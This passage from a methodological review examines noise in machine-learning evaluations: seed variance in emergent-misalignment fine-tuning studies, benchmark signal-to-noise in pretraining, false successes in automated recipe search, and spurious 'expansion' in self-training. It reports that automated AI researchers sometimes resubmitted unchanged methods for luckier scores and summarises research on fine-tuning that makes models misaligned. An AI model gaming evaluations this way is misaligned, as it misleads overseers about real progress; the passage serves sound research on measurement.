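| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* | 1.82 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* | 1.53 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 | −0.37* | −0.02 |

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that only two of the 12 models show consistent emergent misalignment, because only those two passed the significance test on both seeds. This is a harsh way to count, since Llama-3.1-70B missed significance on its first seed with p = 0.051, even though its average effect is larger than Qwen3-235B's.

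The test also accounts only for variation between answers, not between training runs. On its second seed, Llama-3.3-70B behaved significantly better after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code. This difference is more likely to be training noise than a real benefit.

The standard deviation of the difference, pooled across the 11 models with two seeds, is 0.53 points. A two-seed average would then have to exceed about 0.8 points in either direction to count as an effect. The first four models in the table exceed this threshold, but so does gpt-oss-20B in the wrong direction, at −0.97, which suggests that the noise for some models is larger than the pooled estimate.

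Some apparent seed variation is evaluation noise. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compared runs with different learning schedules and found that the largest gap in score between runs shrank as the number of evaluation samples grew.

### EMERGE: narrow intervals from one seed

A benchmark called EMERGE addresses the shortage of questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets thought to cause emergent misalignment. They tested for eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and toxic content, with 3,202 items in total. For each behaviour, the score is the increase in its rate divided by the room it had to increase:

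shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

Averaging these shifts over behaviours and datasets gives a model's susceptibility, where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result.

Domingues and colleagues had 104 combinations to train, so they used one seed for each. They calculated 95% intervals by resampling the test items 300 times. The intervals are very narrow (Gemma-3-12B's is 0.213 to 0.225), and they overlap for only one pair of neighbours in the ranking.

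These intervals show how much the scores might change with other test items. They leave out training noise, as the paper acknowledges, and disagreement between graders. EMERGE averages the scores from two graders. Separately, the graders gave Gemma-3-12B susceptibilities of 0.208 and 0.232, both outside the model's interval.

We can roughly estimate the missing training noise from the paper's benign controls. Domingues and colleagues trained 104 control models on good answers, nearly always to the same prompts, and the standard deviation of their shifts was 0.063. That figure includes both seed noise and real differences between models and datasets. If seed noise alone were that large, an average over 13 datasets would have a standard error of 0.063/√13, or 0.017, and two models would need to differ by about 0.05 to be distinguishable. The four models in the middle of the ranking, at 0.197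 to 0.236, would then be tied, while the top two and bottom two would keep their places. The real noise could be smaller, or larger if training on bad answers is less stable.

Using the same seed for a model and its control does not rule out training randomness as an explanation for the difference between them, although the paper says it does. The seed can fix the starting weights and the data order, but training on different answers changes the weights in different ways, so randomness need not affect both runs equally.

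One control, Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code, had a shift of 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Domingues and colleagues suggest that training on code in general may be responsible, but chance variation in a single run would look the same.

### Insecure code and bad advice as positive controls

A model with emergent misalignment seems an obvious positive control for a safety evaluation, including alignment tests after midtraining, but the treatment often fails.

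Insecure code is the less reliable positive control. It produced significant misalignment in only 7 of Schreiber and Goldstein's 23 model-and-seed runs. In EMERGE, models trained on it had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions, although the broader test found a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Training can also stop before misalignment appears. After 8 of 40 steps, one DeepSeek-V3.1 run had learned 93% of the coding task without detectable misalignment, so checking that a control has learned its material isn't enough to show that it is misaligned.

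Training on bad medical advice lowered the safety scores of all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on it. But their test covers harm and human safety, which are close to the subject of the training data. Only 7 of the 12 models also became less truthful on a separate test, so this positive control is weaker evidence of whether an evaluation can detect misalignment far from the training topic.

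Training on insecure code and training on bad medical advice aren't interchangeable treatments. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity linked to misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. When the same base model was trained on bad medical advice instead, removing that pattern made it more misaligned. Superficial features of the data matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure misalignment almost immediately.

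Neither treatment is certain to work for a refusal test. After Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, it still refused 98.1% of harmful requests, compared with 99.0% before fine-tuning. Training directly on harmful examples had a much larger effect in earlier work cited by Fraser and colleagues, cutting refusals from 100% to about 1%.

A positive control should also show more misalignment than a model fine-tuned on harmless but unusual data. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences and on toilet-themed answers, and found misalignment in 5.9% and 4.5% of coherent responses, respectively. A model trained on bad advice with a misalignment rate of 5% would be hard to tell apart from these.

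EMERGE has its own positive controls, because two of its datasets directly train behaviours that it measures. In six of the eight models, training on false answers raised the hallucination score by 0.48 to 0.995, and training on flattery raised the sycophancy score by 0.22 to 0.83. The shifts were only 0.01 and 0.05 in Gemma-4-31B, and essentially zero in Qwen3.8-27B. EMERGE ranks these two models as the least susceptible to emergent misalignment.

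Qwen3.8-27B's overall susceptibility of 0.001 is weak evidence that it resists emergent misalignment, because the training may hardly have affected it. Domingues and colleagues suggest that LoRA left much of the model's unusual architecture untouched. Gemma-4-31B is a less clear case because training did change its behaviour, raising its deception score by 0.425. The controls are also imprecise, with only 23 hallucination items and 71 sycophancy items, and none of these items cover subjects in the training data. Testing both models on new questions about the subjects they were trained on would show whether they had learned the bad behaviour.

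## Small gains in pretraining, where repeated runs are expensive

A team can usually fine-tune a small model five times, but pretraining takes far more compute. The Allen Institute for AI used about 23,000 GPU-hours on 20 models with one billion parameters each for *Signal and Noise*, its August 2025 study of benchmark reliability. That is roughly three days on 16 GPUs per model, and commercial chatbots are much larger. Detecting a gain as large as the standard deviation between runs takes about 16 runs per arm, or 32 in total, which at this size would take about 37,000 GPU-hours. Many of the gains pretraining teams look for are a percent or less, and may be smaller than that standard deviation.

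Teams therefore compare recipes on small models, often with one run each, and use the best recipe for the large model. They need an estimate of the noise that takes little compute, and some assurance that the best recipe for small models will also be best at full size.

### Estimating noise from the last checkpoints

*Signal and Noise* compares four measures of noise using 20 models. Ten differed only in their starting weights, and the other ten differed only in the order of their training data. All were tested at many checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training.

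- Initialisation noise is the standard deviation between models with different starting weights, after averaging each model's score over its last checkpoints.
- Data-order noise is the same calculation for models that read the data in different orders.
- Whole-run variation is the average size of the change in score from one checkpoint to the next, minus the average net improvement per checkpoint. It is zero for a score that only ever rises.
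- Last-checkpoint noise is the standard deviation of the scores at the final checkpoints of a single run, divided by their mean.

Last-checkpoint noise requires no extra training, and it tracked the other three closely. Across benchmarks, it accounted for 82% of the variation in initialisation noise, 86% of that in data-order noise and 95% of that in whole-run variation. This is probably because a model scores competing answers almost equally on some questions, so any small change in its weights can flip the answers, whether it comes from a new seed or another thousand steps of training. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model spanned a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of training.

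These correlations show that a benchmark that is noisy by one measure tends to be noisy by the others, but not that the measures give the same amount of noise. If initialisation noise were twice last-checkpoint noise on every benchmark, the correlation would be perfect, but a noise band built from the checkpoints would be half as wide as it should be. A team that wants to use checkpoints to set a threshold should first measure the ratio between the two kinds of noise on a model small enough to retrain.

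The spread between late checkpoints can also fail as a substitute for repeated runs because all the checkpoints come from the same starting weights. If those weights lead to an unusually good model, every late checkpoint will share the advantage, and the spread won't reflect it. Many recipes also lower the learning rate towards zero at the end of training, which makes the last checkpoints more alike without making separate runs more alike.

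The study recommends 20 checkpoints for a fairly precise estimate of the standard deviation. It drew random sets of 20 from the last 30 checkpoints of a seven-billion-parameter model. For most benchmarks, the standard deviation of a set was within 20% of the standard deviation of all 30 at least 95% of the time. This test overstates the precision, because each set contained two-thirds of the data it was compared with. With 20 independent scores from a normal distribution, the estimated standard deviation has about a 78% chance of being within 20% of the true value.

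A single anomalous checkpoint can also dominate the estimate of the standard deviation. For the average over all tasks, sets of five checkpoints out of 30 met even a very loose criterion only 83% of the time. A random set of five also leaves out any particular checkpoint 83% of the time, so one anomalous checkpoint probably explains the failures. Plotting the scores before calculating the standard deviation would reveal it.

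### Predicting whether the small-scale winner is right

Like the jammed bathroom scale, a benchmark can have low noise and still be useless for ranking models. *Signal and Noise* therefore divides signal by noise:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across models of similar training cost

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / last-checkpoint noise

In one comparison, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, had nearly the same signal, at 0.054 and 0.056. Their noise was 0.004 and 0.010, so the signal-to-noise ratio was about 14 for MMLU and 6 for CommonsenseQA.

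To test whether the signal-to-noise ratio predicts good decisions, the researchers used models trained on 25 collections of text. For each of the 300 pairs of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better one-billion-parameter model. They call the share of pairs where it did decision accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. The ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks, while signal alone and noise alone predicted it poorly.

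The table shows decision accuracy when 150-million-parameter models predict the ranking of the larger ones. The two right-hand columns use bits per byte on the text of the correct answer instead of each benchmark's usual score.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Decision accuracy | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 46% | 7.0 | 77% |
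| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.9 | 51% | 88.6 | 90% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 68% | 41.8 | 95% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 11.8 | 74% | 14.9 | 95% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 21.0 | 93% | 64.6 | 93% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 23.8 | 60% | 29.0 | 62% |

Models this small solve almost no mathematics problems, so choosing a recipe by their GSM8K scores was no better than chance. The models still differed measurably in how well they predicted the answer text. Scoring them on this, in bits per byte, improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks, although a model that assigns the right answer a higher probability won't necessarily produce it when asked.

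A high ratio does not guarantee the right choice. On SQuAD, scores were well separated and stable, but those of the small models pointed to the right collection only 60% of the time. A recipe can be reliably better at one size and worse at another, and reducing noise would not correct for that.

The ratio is also a poor guide to whether a benchmark can detect a one-percent gain, because it measures the distance between the best and worst recipes. Suppose the ratio is 12 and the 25 recipes are evenly spaced. Neighbouring recipes then differ by half a standard deviation, but two single runs must differ by about 2.8 standard deviations to pass the usual 5% threshold. The benchmark would identify the bad recipes, but the order of the good ones would be mostly due to chance.

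Averaging the last few checkpoints, for both the small and the large models, takes little compute and raised decision accuracy on the 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%, but it changed accuracy by less than a point on most individual benchmarks. Adding questions doesn't always reduce noise. Of the six benchmarks whose size the researchers varied, a generated one with over 30,000 questions had the highest checkpoint noise, and 300 questions from ARC Easy were less noisy. The best benchmark also depends on model size. SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, had a ratio of 8.7 for models of about 1.5 billion parameters and 2.0 at 32 billion.

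### Seven more runs of one small model

In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (April 2026), Giles Thomas measured how much of the noise in a small pretraining run came from the starting weights. He had previously tested eight changes to the training recipe for a 163-million-parameter GPT-2-style model, with one run each. A run took almost three and a half hours on eight rented processors and cost over $50. The baseline's loss on test text was 3.692 (lower is better), and six of the changes reduced it by 0.013 to 0.090, or about 0.35% to 2.4%.

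Thomas then trained the unchanged baseline seven more times. One run used the original seed on a different machine more than a month later and produced exactly the same weights, so hardware added no noise. In the other six, he changed the seed for the starting weights, the seed for the rest of training, or both. Most of the randomness during training came from dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the model's internal activity at each step.

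| What varied | Losses, including shared runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Training randomness only | 3.6915, 3.6814, 3.6805 | 0.0061 |
| Starting weights only | 3.6814, 3.6739, 3.6643 | 0.0085 |
| Both | 3.6915, 3.6735, 3.6536 | 0.0190 |

The standard deviations here are recalculated from the losses. Thomas gives 0.0087, 0.0121 and 0.0155, but he didn't divide by the number of runs for the first two, and he divided by three instead of two for the third.

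All six runs with a new seed beat the original baseline, by 0.010 to 0.038. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of training updates, had appeared to gain 0.014 over that baseline, and four of the six runs gained more than that. The original baseline was evidently an unlucky run, which made every change tested against it look better than it was.

Thomas concludes that starting weights matter more than randomness during training, and thinks it "vanishingly unlikely" that the small sample explains the difference. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because if both sources were equally noisy, two sets of three runs would have standard deviations at least this far apart 68% of the time.

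The distinction still matters for choosing a noise band. Most of his changes left the starting weights unchanged, so he compared them with the smaller spread. With the correct multiplier for three runs, that band extends from 3.654 to 3.715. Three gains fall outside it: a new learning-rate schedule (3.602), no dropout (3.641) and a different weight decay (3.643). But these gains have been shown for only one set of starting weights. The band that allows for both kinds of randomness extends from 3.579 to 3.767, and all six gains fall inside it. Only the two changes that made the model clearly worse, by 0.175 and 0.182, fall outside.

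To get a more general result economically, researchers can train the baseline and the changed recipe from the same starting weights, repeat this for several sets of weights, and analyse the difference within each pair. Random variation due to the starting weights then partly cancels.

### False successes in automated search

AI agents can now test far more recipes than Thomas did. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents ran 1,197 trials on three training tasks without people choosing the proposals. They improved the starting recipes by 0.81%, 4.59% and 38.7%. Noise is unlikely to explain the 38.7% gain, but it could explain the 0.81% gain, depending on how much results on that task vary between repeated runs.

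*Who Moved the Frontier?* (November 2026) reports noise measurements from a very small pretraining task. The researchers trained a 50-million-parameter model on a desktop computer for five minutes at a time and scored it in bits per byte. They tried every combination of three changes in 26 runs, with a pooled standard deviation of 0.038. Halving the model's depth setting improved the score by 0.353, about nine times the standard deviation, and halving the batch size improved it by 0.121, about three times. Doubling one learning rate made no detectable difference.

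Pooling hid large differences in noise between the recipes. When the researchers trained four of the recipes with ten new seeds each, the standard deviation was 0.011 for the unchanged recipe, 0.035 with the smaller batch, 0.045 with the smaller depth setting and 0.112 with both changes. If the band came from ten runs of the unchanged recipe, a single run of a recipe as noisy as the one with both changes would fall outside it about four times in five, even with no average effect. An automated search that keeps the best single scores will therefore tend to favour unstable recipes.

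The same researchers tested renaming a variable in the code, a change that could not help. They compared one run of the renamed code with one run of the original and accepted the change if it scored better. It passed 8 times out of 20, where chance would give 10. When they averaged three runs for each version and required a gain of 0.031, it failed all six times.

Requiring a minimum gain reduces false successes, but many remain if the minimum is low. The earlier estimate that a one-seed check credits about one in seven useless changes comes from Mengye Ren's *Outerloop* (November 2026), which *Who Moved the Frontier?* cites. The estimate is based on 693 runs of a benchmark modelled on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. To be credited, a change had to save at least 64 optimizer steps (updates to the model's weights).

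If each of 20 useless changes has a one-in-seven chance of passing, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − (6/7)^20, or about 95%, and on average there will be about three. The last column of the table shows the gain required to keep the chance of any false success at 5%, in standard deviations of the measured difference between the new recipe and the baseline.

| Useless changes tried | Chance of a false success at one in seven | Gain required for a 5% chance overall |
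|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 1.64 |
| 5 | 54% | 2.32 |
| 20 | 95% | 2.80 |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 3.28 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 3.88 |

If the noise follows a bell curve, the 64-step minimum is only 1.07 of these standard deviations. To keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5% across 20 attempts, the minimum would have to be about 168 steps. The table's figures also depend on the team knowing the standard deviation well. If the team estimates it from only five baseline runs, the 2.80 in the third row becomes about 5.6.

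The 95% figure applies only if every comparison has a fresh baseline run. If all 20 comparisons use the same baseline run, the chance of at least one false success falls to about 62%, but false successes tend to occur together, because an unlucky baseline, like Thomas's, can make many changes look like improvements.

Lucky scores also inflate the measured gains. In one simulation in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, the scores used to decide acceptance added up to an improvement of 6.97 bits per byte, when the true total was 3.19. Keeping a lucky score as the record also makes real progress harder to detect. If the record is the best of 20 equivalent runs, a recipe that is truly better by one standard deviation will beat it in a single run only about one time in five. Rerunning the current best recipe for each comparison avoids this.

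### Confirming a gain on fresh seeds

Raising the threshold also rejects real gains. At the 2.80 threshold for 20 attempts, a real gain of two standard deviations would pass only 21% of the time. A lenient first check followed by fresh runs works much better. For example, each change that passes the 64-step check could get three new runs, whose average must beat the average of three new baseline runs by the same 64 steps. The chance of any false success among 20 useless changes would then fall from 95% to about 9%, and the real gain would pass both checks 78% of the time. Only about three useless changes would reach the second check, so it would add few runs.

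The second check works because luck in the first runs doesn't carry over to new ones. The deciding score should therefore come only from the new runs, since averaging in the original score would reintroduce some of that luck.

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that follows this order, although it designs controllers for spacecraft and aircraft problems and doesn't train language models. The system runs a fixed baseline on several seeds to measure the noise, lets the agent search, and then reruns the top few candidates on seeds that the search never used. It counts a gain only if the gain exceeds the noise by a set margin and the solution works on every seed. Finally, it undoes the agent's edits one at a time to find which ones produced the gain.

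New seeds don't help if the search has adapted to the test questions. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored better. When 16 questions were used to choose between versions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on separate questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. A final check should therefore use new questions as well as new seeds. None of the stricter acceptance rules they tested did better over a whole run than keeping whichever version scored higher. A stricter rule therefore makes individual claims more reliable but doesn't necessarily produce a better final system.

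Agents can also exploit the noise. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated researchers sometimes resubmitted an unchanged method to get a luckier score. A commenter on the post *automated alignment runs are hard to study* also reports trouble with "lottery-farming" in automated research. *Who Moved the Frontier?* cites a similar case from a contest to design circuits for quantum computers. Each submission contained a number that determined the test inputs without affecting the circuit, so participants could search in advance for a number that gave favourable inputs. Of 400 accepted submissions, 19 had changed only that number. The paper proposes drawing the test inputs after submission.

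Fresh runs alone don't remove the incentive to resubmit. The same paper simulates a contest with a $20,000 budget in which one participant submits 100 copies of the current best solution. The copies earned $16,707 on average when the same runs decided both acceptance and payment, and $6,172 when fresh runs decided payment. With fresh runs, a fee of about $62 per submission reduced the profit to roughly zero. In a laboratory, a fixed limit on submissions would have a similar effect if repeated attempts at confirmation also counted towards it.

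Letting an agent decide how often to re-test may not work well. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five language models 60 noisy measurements each to find the best candidate in simulated laboratory tests. On the main task, Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75 to 94% of their measurements to re-test candidates, and missed better ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% for re-tests and often chose its winner from a single reading. All five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, ended with a worse candidate than a simple scripted rule that used about 24% for re-tests. When Karim and Keon replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro's last round with re-tests of its leading candidates, they recovered only about a quarter of what it had lost by picking the wrong one. They suggest spreading re-tests through the whole search.

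## A self-training study that measured its noise on an untrained model

The automated searches evaluated each change by its average score, which can hide what happened to individual problems. A model that learns to solve ten problems but can no longer solve nine others scores only one problem higher. Some researchers who study self-training, in which a model trains on its own answers, therefore list the problems the model starts or stops solving. Each entry is based on two noisy measurements of one problem, so the list can include many apparent changes that are only noise.

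In *Phantom Gains*, published in August 2026, Xu and colleagues counted how many such changes appear without further training. They evaluated a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, in the same way as its self-trained versions. By common ways of counting, the frozen copy lost the ability to solve nine problems on one test and gained the ability to solve six others. On another test, it solved seven problems that it had seemed unable to solve.

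### Training on filtered answers

Self-training ran for three rounds. In each round, the model attempted 256 mathematics problems, and the researchers then trained it with LoRA on a selection of its own solutions. They compared three methods:

- STaR samples four solutions to each problem and keeps one whose final answer matches the answer key.
- Majority voting samples eight, treats the most common final answer as correct and keeps a solution that reached it. It needs no answer key.
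- A reinforcement learning version takes the same vote but learns from all eight solutions, making those that agree with the majority more likely and the others less likely.

The positive control was distillation, in which Qwen3-8B trained on correct solutions written by gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model from OpenAI. Training on a stronger model's solutions should enable Qwen3-8B to solve some problems it couldn't solve before.

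The first comparison was unfair to self-training. Majority voting, run as its developers specified, trained on the 60 test problems without their answers and kept about 50 solutions per round, while distillation kept about 247 per round from a separate set of problems. Xu and colleagues therefore reran the methods on one shared set of problems. Majority voting then kept 246 to 254 solutions per round and distillation kept 246 to 249. STaR kept 205 to 220 because checking against the answer key removed more solutions than voting did.

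The researchers collected 128 sampled answers and one greedy answer for each test problem. They used 200 problems from MATH-500, all 60 from the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions, and 1,163 medium-difficulty problems that the untrained model solved roughly half the time.

### Nine problems lost and six gained

The simplest way to list gains and losses is to compare one greedy answer to each problem before training with one after. When Xu and colleagues did this with the frozen copy on the 200 MATH-500 problems, nine answers went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Without the frozen copy, a study could have attributed these changes to training and reported three abilities lost for every two gained. On the medium-difficulty problems, 220 of the 1,163 answers (19%) changed between right and wrong.

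Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes differences between greedy answers to batch size, which changes with a server's traffic. Batch size can affect the order in which the server adds numbers, and therefore how the sum is rounded. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding can determine which one the model picks, and everything after that token may differ.

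Thinking Machines sent a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

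Xu and colleagues tested whether batching explained their verdict flips. With batched requests, 16 of 200 verdicts flipped between two passes, compared with 4 when the requests ran one at a time. If batching had no effect, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The 4 flips in the one-at-a-time run may have the same cause, since the model ran on a hosted service where other customers' requests could have shared the server.

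The flipped verdicts were very weak evidence of what the model could do. It solved one of the "lost" problems in 89.8% of its sampled answers both before and after. Its solve rate on one of the "gained" problems fell from 13.3% to 2.3%.

A team that controls its own server can remove this artefact. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) used a fixed build of the server software to test an untrained four-billion-parameter Qwen model twice on 889 questions about what short programs print, and the two runs agreed on every question. Training still introduced noise. When Schröder repeated some training runs on the same data with a different seed, between 90 and 144 of 2,340 answers switched between right and wrong, although average accuracy stayed about the same.

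### Losses that were too large to be noise

Xu and colleagues replaced the single greedy answer with the solve rate over 128 samples. They counted a problem as solved if the rate was at least one half, and added a margin so that small shifts across that threshold would not count as changes. On the same 200 MATH-500 problems, the frozen copy then gained no problems and lost one.

A fair noise estimate also has to use as many evaluations as the trained model received. The researchers had tested each trained model four times, once at the start and once after each round, which gave each problem more chances to count as a gain or loss than two tests would. On the medium-difficulty problems, two evaluations of the frozen copy produced 4 gains and 5 losses, while sequences of four produced a median of 10 gains and 8 losses.

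STaR was far outside that range, gaining 149 problems and losing 106 while its average accuracy rose by 5.6 points. In 58 of the 106 losses, the solve rate fell by more than 23.4 points, the largest movement of any problem in 20 frozen comparisons. Majority voting produced similarly large losses. The untrained model correctly counted the binary digits of 199 in 104 of 128 attempts. After majority voting, it succeeded in only 8, and it usually failed by miscounting the ones. The problems came from a public training set that Qwen had probably already seen, so training may have caused some of the losses by disrupting memorized answers.

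To see the effect of training noise, Xu and colleagues trained STaR and majority voting on two more seeds each and scored every seed on the same 175 problems. STaR gained more problems than it lost on every seed. Majority voting would have looked safe from its first seed alone, which gained 20 problems and lost 11, but its second gained 19 and lost 29, and its third gained 18 and lost 24.

### Seven problems "solved" without training

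Self-training can raise accuracy by making a model more consistent on problems it already solves some of the time, which researchers call sharpening, or by making new problems solvable, which they call expansion. STaR sharpened the model on a simple remainder problem, raising its solve rate from 24 in 128 to 128 in 128. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in chemistry, where self-training raised single-answer accuracy by about 13 points but raised the share of reactions solved at least once in nine attempts by only about 4.

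A common measure of expansion comes from comparing many attempts before and after training. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, define it as follows, with the same number of attempts for both models:

expansion rate = problems the trained model solves at least once and the base model never solves / all problems in the test

They apply it to problems the base model has already failed, so every solution from the trained model counts as expansion. Xu and colleagues did the same with AIME, dividing by the number of problems the base model had failed.

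The frozen copy failed all 128 attempts at 25 of the 60 AIME problems. When Xu and colleagues tested it again, it solved seven of those 25, each once. Its expansion rate was 7/25, or 0.28. Self-training by majority vote on the AIME problems had a rate of 0.14.

These seven solutions are what chance would produce. Suppose a model solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts. It has a 53% chance of failing all 128, and if it does, it has a 47% chance of at least one success in the next 128. A list of problems with no successes will therefore include some where the model was unlucky, and on a second test its score on that list can only stay at zero or rise. The count also ignores how often the trained model succeeds. On one of the seven problems, the frozen copy was right once in 128 attempts and the distilled model 49 times, yet each result counts as one expansion.

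Mayilvahanan and colleagues use 1,024 attempts per problem, which reduces the artefact but doesn't remove it. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 36% chance of missing it in all 1,024. This doesn't undermine their main finding, because they report that models trained with reinforcement learning solved few of the problems, and lucky solutions could only have made those models look better.

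An exam built from questions a model got wrong can mislead even when repeated tests agree perfectly. Schröder built the 889-question exam from items that the base model had missed. After one round of training, the number of correct answers rose from 12 to between 92 and 131. On a separate exam of 2,340 questions, chosen without regard to the base model's answers, the same round raised accuracy only from 8.3% to 8.7%. Any change in the weights corrects some answers and spoils others, and an exam made of missed questions shows mainly the improvements. The frozen control could not reveal this, but a sham-trained control might have.

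### Why one frozen comparison was not enough

The obvious fix is to require at least two correct answers in 128 before a problem counts as newly solved. The frozen copy had answered each of its seven newly solved problems correctly only once, so its rate fell from 0.28 to zero. But zero out of 25 is still a noisy result. If chance makes 5.8% of such problems pass the stricter rule, a single comparison will still find none about 22% of the time.

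Xu and colleagues already had the data for a better estimate. They had tested the untrained model on AIME before each training run, and these tests, together with those of the frozen copy, gave eleven independent evaluations. Treating any one as "before" and any other as "after" gives 11 × 10 = 110 comparisons with no training in between.

| Correct answers required, out of 128 | One frozen comparison | Average of 110 frozen comparisons | Majority voting | Distillation |
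|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.280 | 0.176 | 0.143 | 0.545 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.058 | 0.048 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.023 | 0 | 0.455 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.003 | 0 | 0.364 |

The majority-voting column comes from the original run on the test problems themselves. Its rate under the two-answer rule was 0.048, or one problem out of 21. That is slightly less than chance produces, based on the average of the 110 frozen comparisons, though it would look like a small real expansion next to the single frozen comparison.

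The 110 comparisons are much weaker evidence than 110 separate experiments, because each evaluation appears in 20 of them and one unusual evaluation would affect all 20. Xu and colleagues therefore calculated their 95% interval by resampling whole evaluations, which gave a range of 0.038 to 0.078. This interval is approximate because there were only eleven evaluations to resample.

They also repeated the calculation with every subset of the eleven evaluations. With four evaluations, the number a study with three trained arms and a frozen control would have, the estimate ranged from 0.022 to 0.098. With nine, it ranged from 0.043 to 0.066. They conclude that about nine are enough, but this test understates the uncertainty for larger subsets, because any two sets of nine share at least seven evaluations and the spread with all eleven is zero by construction. The interval from 0.038 to 0.078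 better reflects the remaining uncertainty.

Calculating the noise instead of measuring it would have given too low a figure. The researchers calculated an expected rate of 0.044 by assuming that each problem's true solve rate equalled its average over all eleven evaluations. Under that assumption, any problem the model never solved has a true solve rate of zero, so the calculation leaves out the lucky successes that cause the artefact.

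### A test for each problem

Xu and colleagues then dropped the fixed threshold and tested each problem separately.

1. Pool the eleven baseline evaluations, giving 1,408 untrained answers to each problem.
2. Compare the trained model's successes in 128 attempts with the baseline's in 1,408, using Fisher's exact test. This gives the probability that the trained model would have at least that many of the combined successes if training made no difference.
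3. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, at the 5% level, across all 60 problems.
4. Check the procedure by holding out one baseline evaluation and testing it as if it came from a trained model. Repeat this for all eleven.

For a problem that the untrained model never solved, one success in 128 gives a p-value of 128/1,536, or 8.3%. A single success, which counted as expansion under the old rule, is therefore unremarkable. Two successes give 0.7%, and three give 0.06%.

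Pooling the eleven evaluations assumes that they differ only through random sampling, which was worth checking because the model ran on a hosted service. The counts varied almost exactly as much as they would from sampling alone, and none of the held-out evaluations triggered a detection on any problem. With only eleven trials, however, the true chance that an untrained model triggers at least one detection could still be as high as 24%.

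### The distillation control

The table gives the AIME results from the matched comparison. "Rarely solved" means the untrained model solved a problem at most five times in 1,408 attempts. This group has 22 problems, including ten that the model never solved.

| Training | Change in accuracy, in points | Rarely solved problems improved, of 22 | Never-solved problems improved, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
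| Majority voting, seed 1 | +3.3 | 2 | 0 |
| Majority voting, seed 2 | −1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority voting, seed 3 | +0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| STaR | +1.8 | 2 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | +1.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Distillation, seed 1 | +13.0 | 10 | 3 |
| Distillation, seed 2 | +14.7 | 11 | 4 |
| Distillation, seed 3 | +15.8 | 8 | 2 |

The control worked. Distillation raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points on every seed and improved 8 to 11 of the rarely solved problems, while self-training improved zero to two. Across three seeds each, distillation improved an average of 8.7 more problems than majority voting. That difference is about eight times its standard error, well outside training noise.

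Distillation improved nearly everything, so its lead on the hard problems could reflect a larger general gain. Xu and colleagues checked this with a regression that estimates how much each method helped the rarely solved problems beyond its effect on the rest. Distillation's extra effect on the odds of a correct answer was about seven times STaR's, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 13. They conclude that a uniform improvement accounts for the self-training results, but their table suggests otherwise, because STaR, the reference method, also had an extra effect of about threefold. The evidence does support the more modest conclusion that distillation favoured the hard problems much more strongly than STaR did.

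In the distillation control, the student also copied its teacher's long-winded style. On the medium-difficulty problems, the share of answers cut off at the 2,048-token limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after one round. The grader marks unfinished answers as wrong, so distillation appeared to make the model lose the ability to solve 177 problems, more than either STaR or majority voting did. Xu and colleagues excluded those losses. Among finished answers, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, although that comparison is rough because easier problems tend to have shorter answers.

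On AIME the limit was 8,192 tokens, and the distilled models still ran out of space in 36 to 46% of their answers. An unfinished answer can't count as a success, so distillation, the positive control, might have improved even more problems with a higher limit.

The reinforcement learning result needs more caution because all three seeds ended in endless repetition, one of them after a single round. The seed in the table had 76% of its answers cut off, so its count of one improved problem is a minimum and is weak evidence of what a stable version would do.

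### What the null result covers

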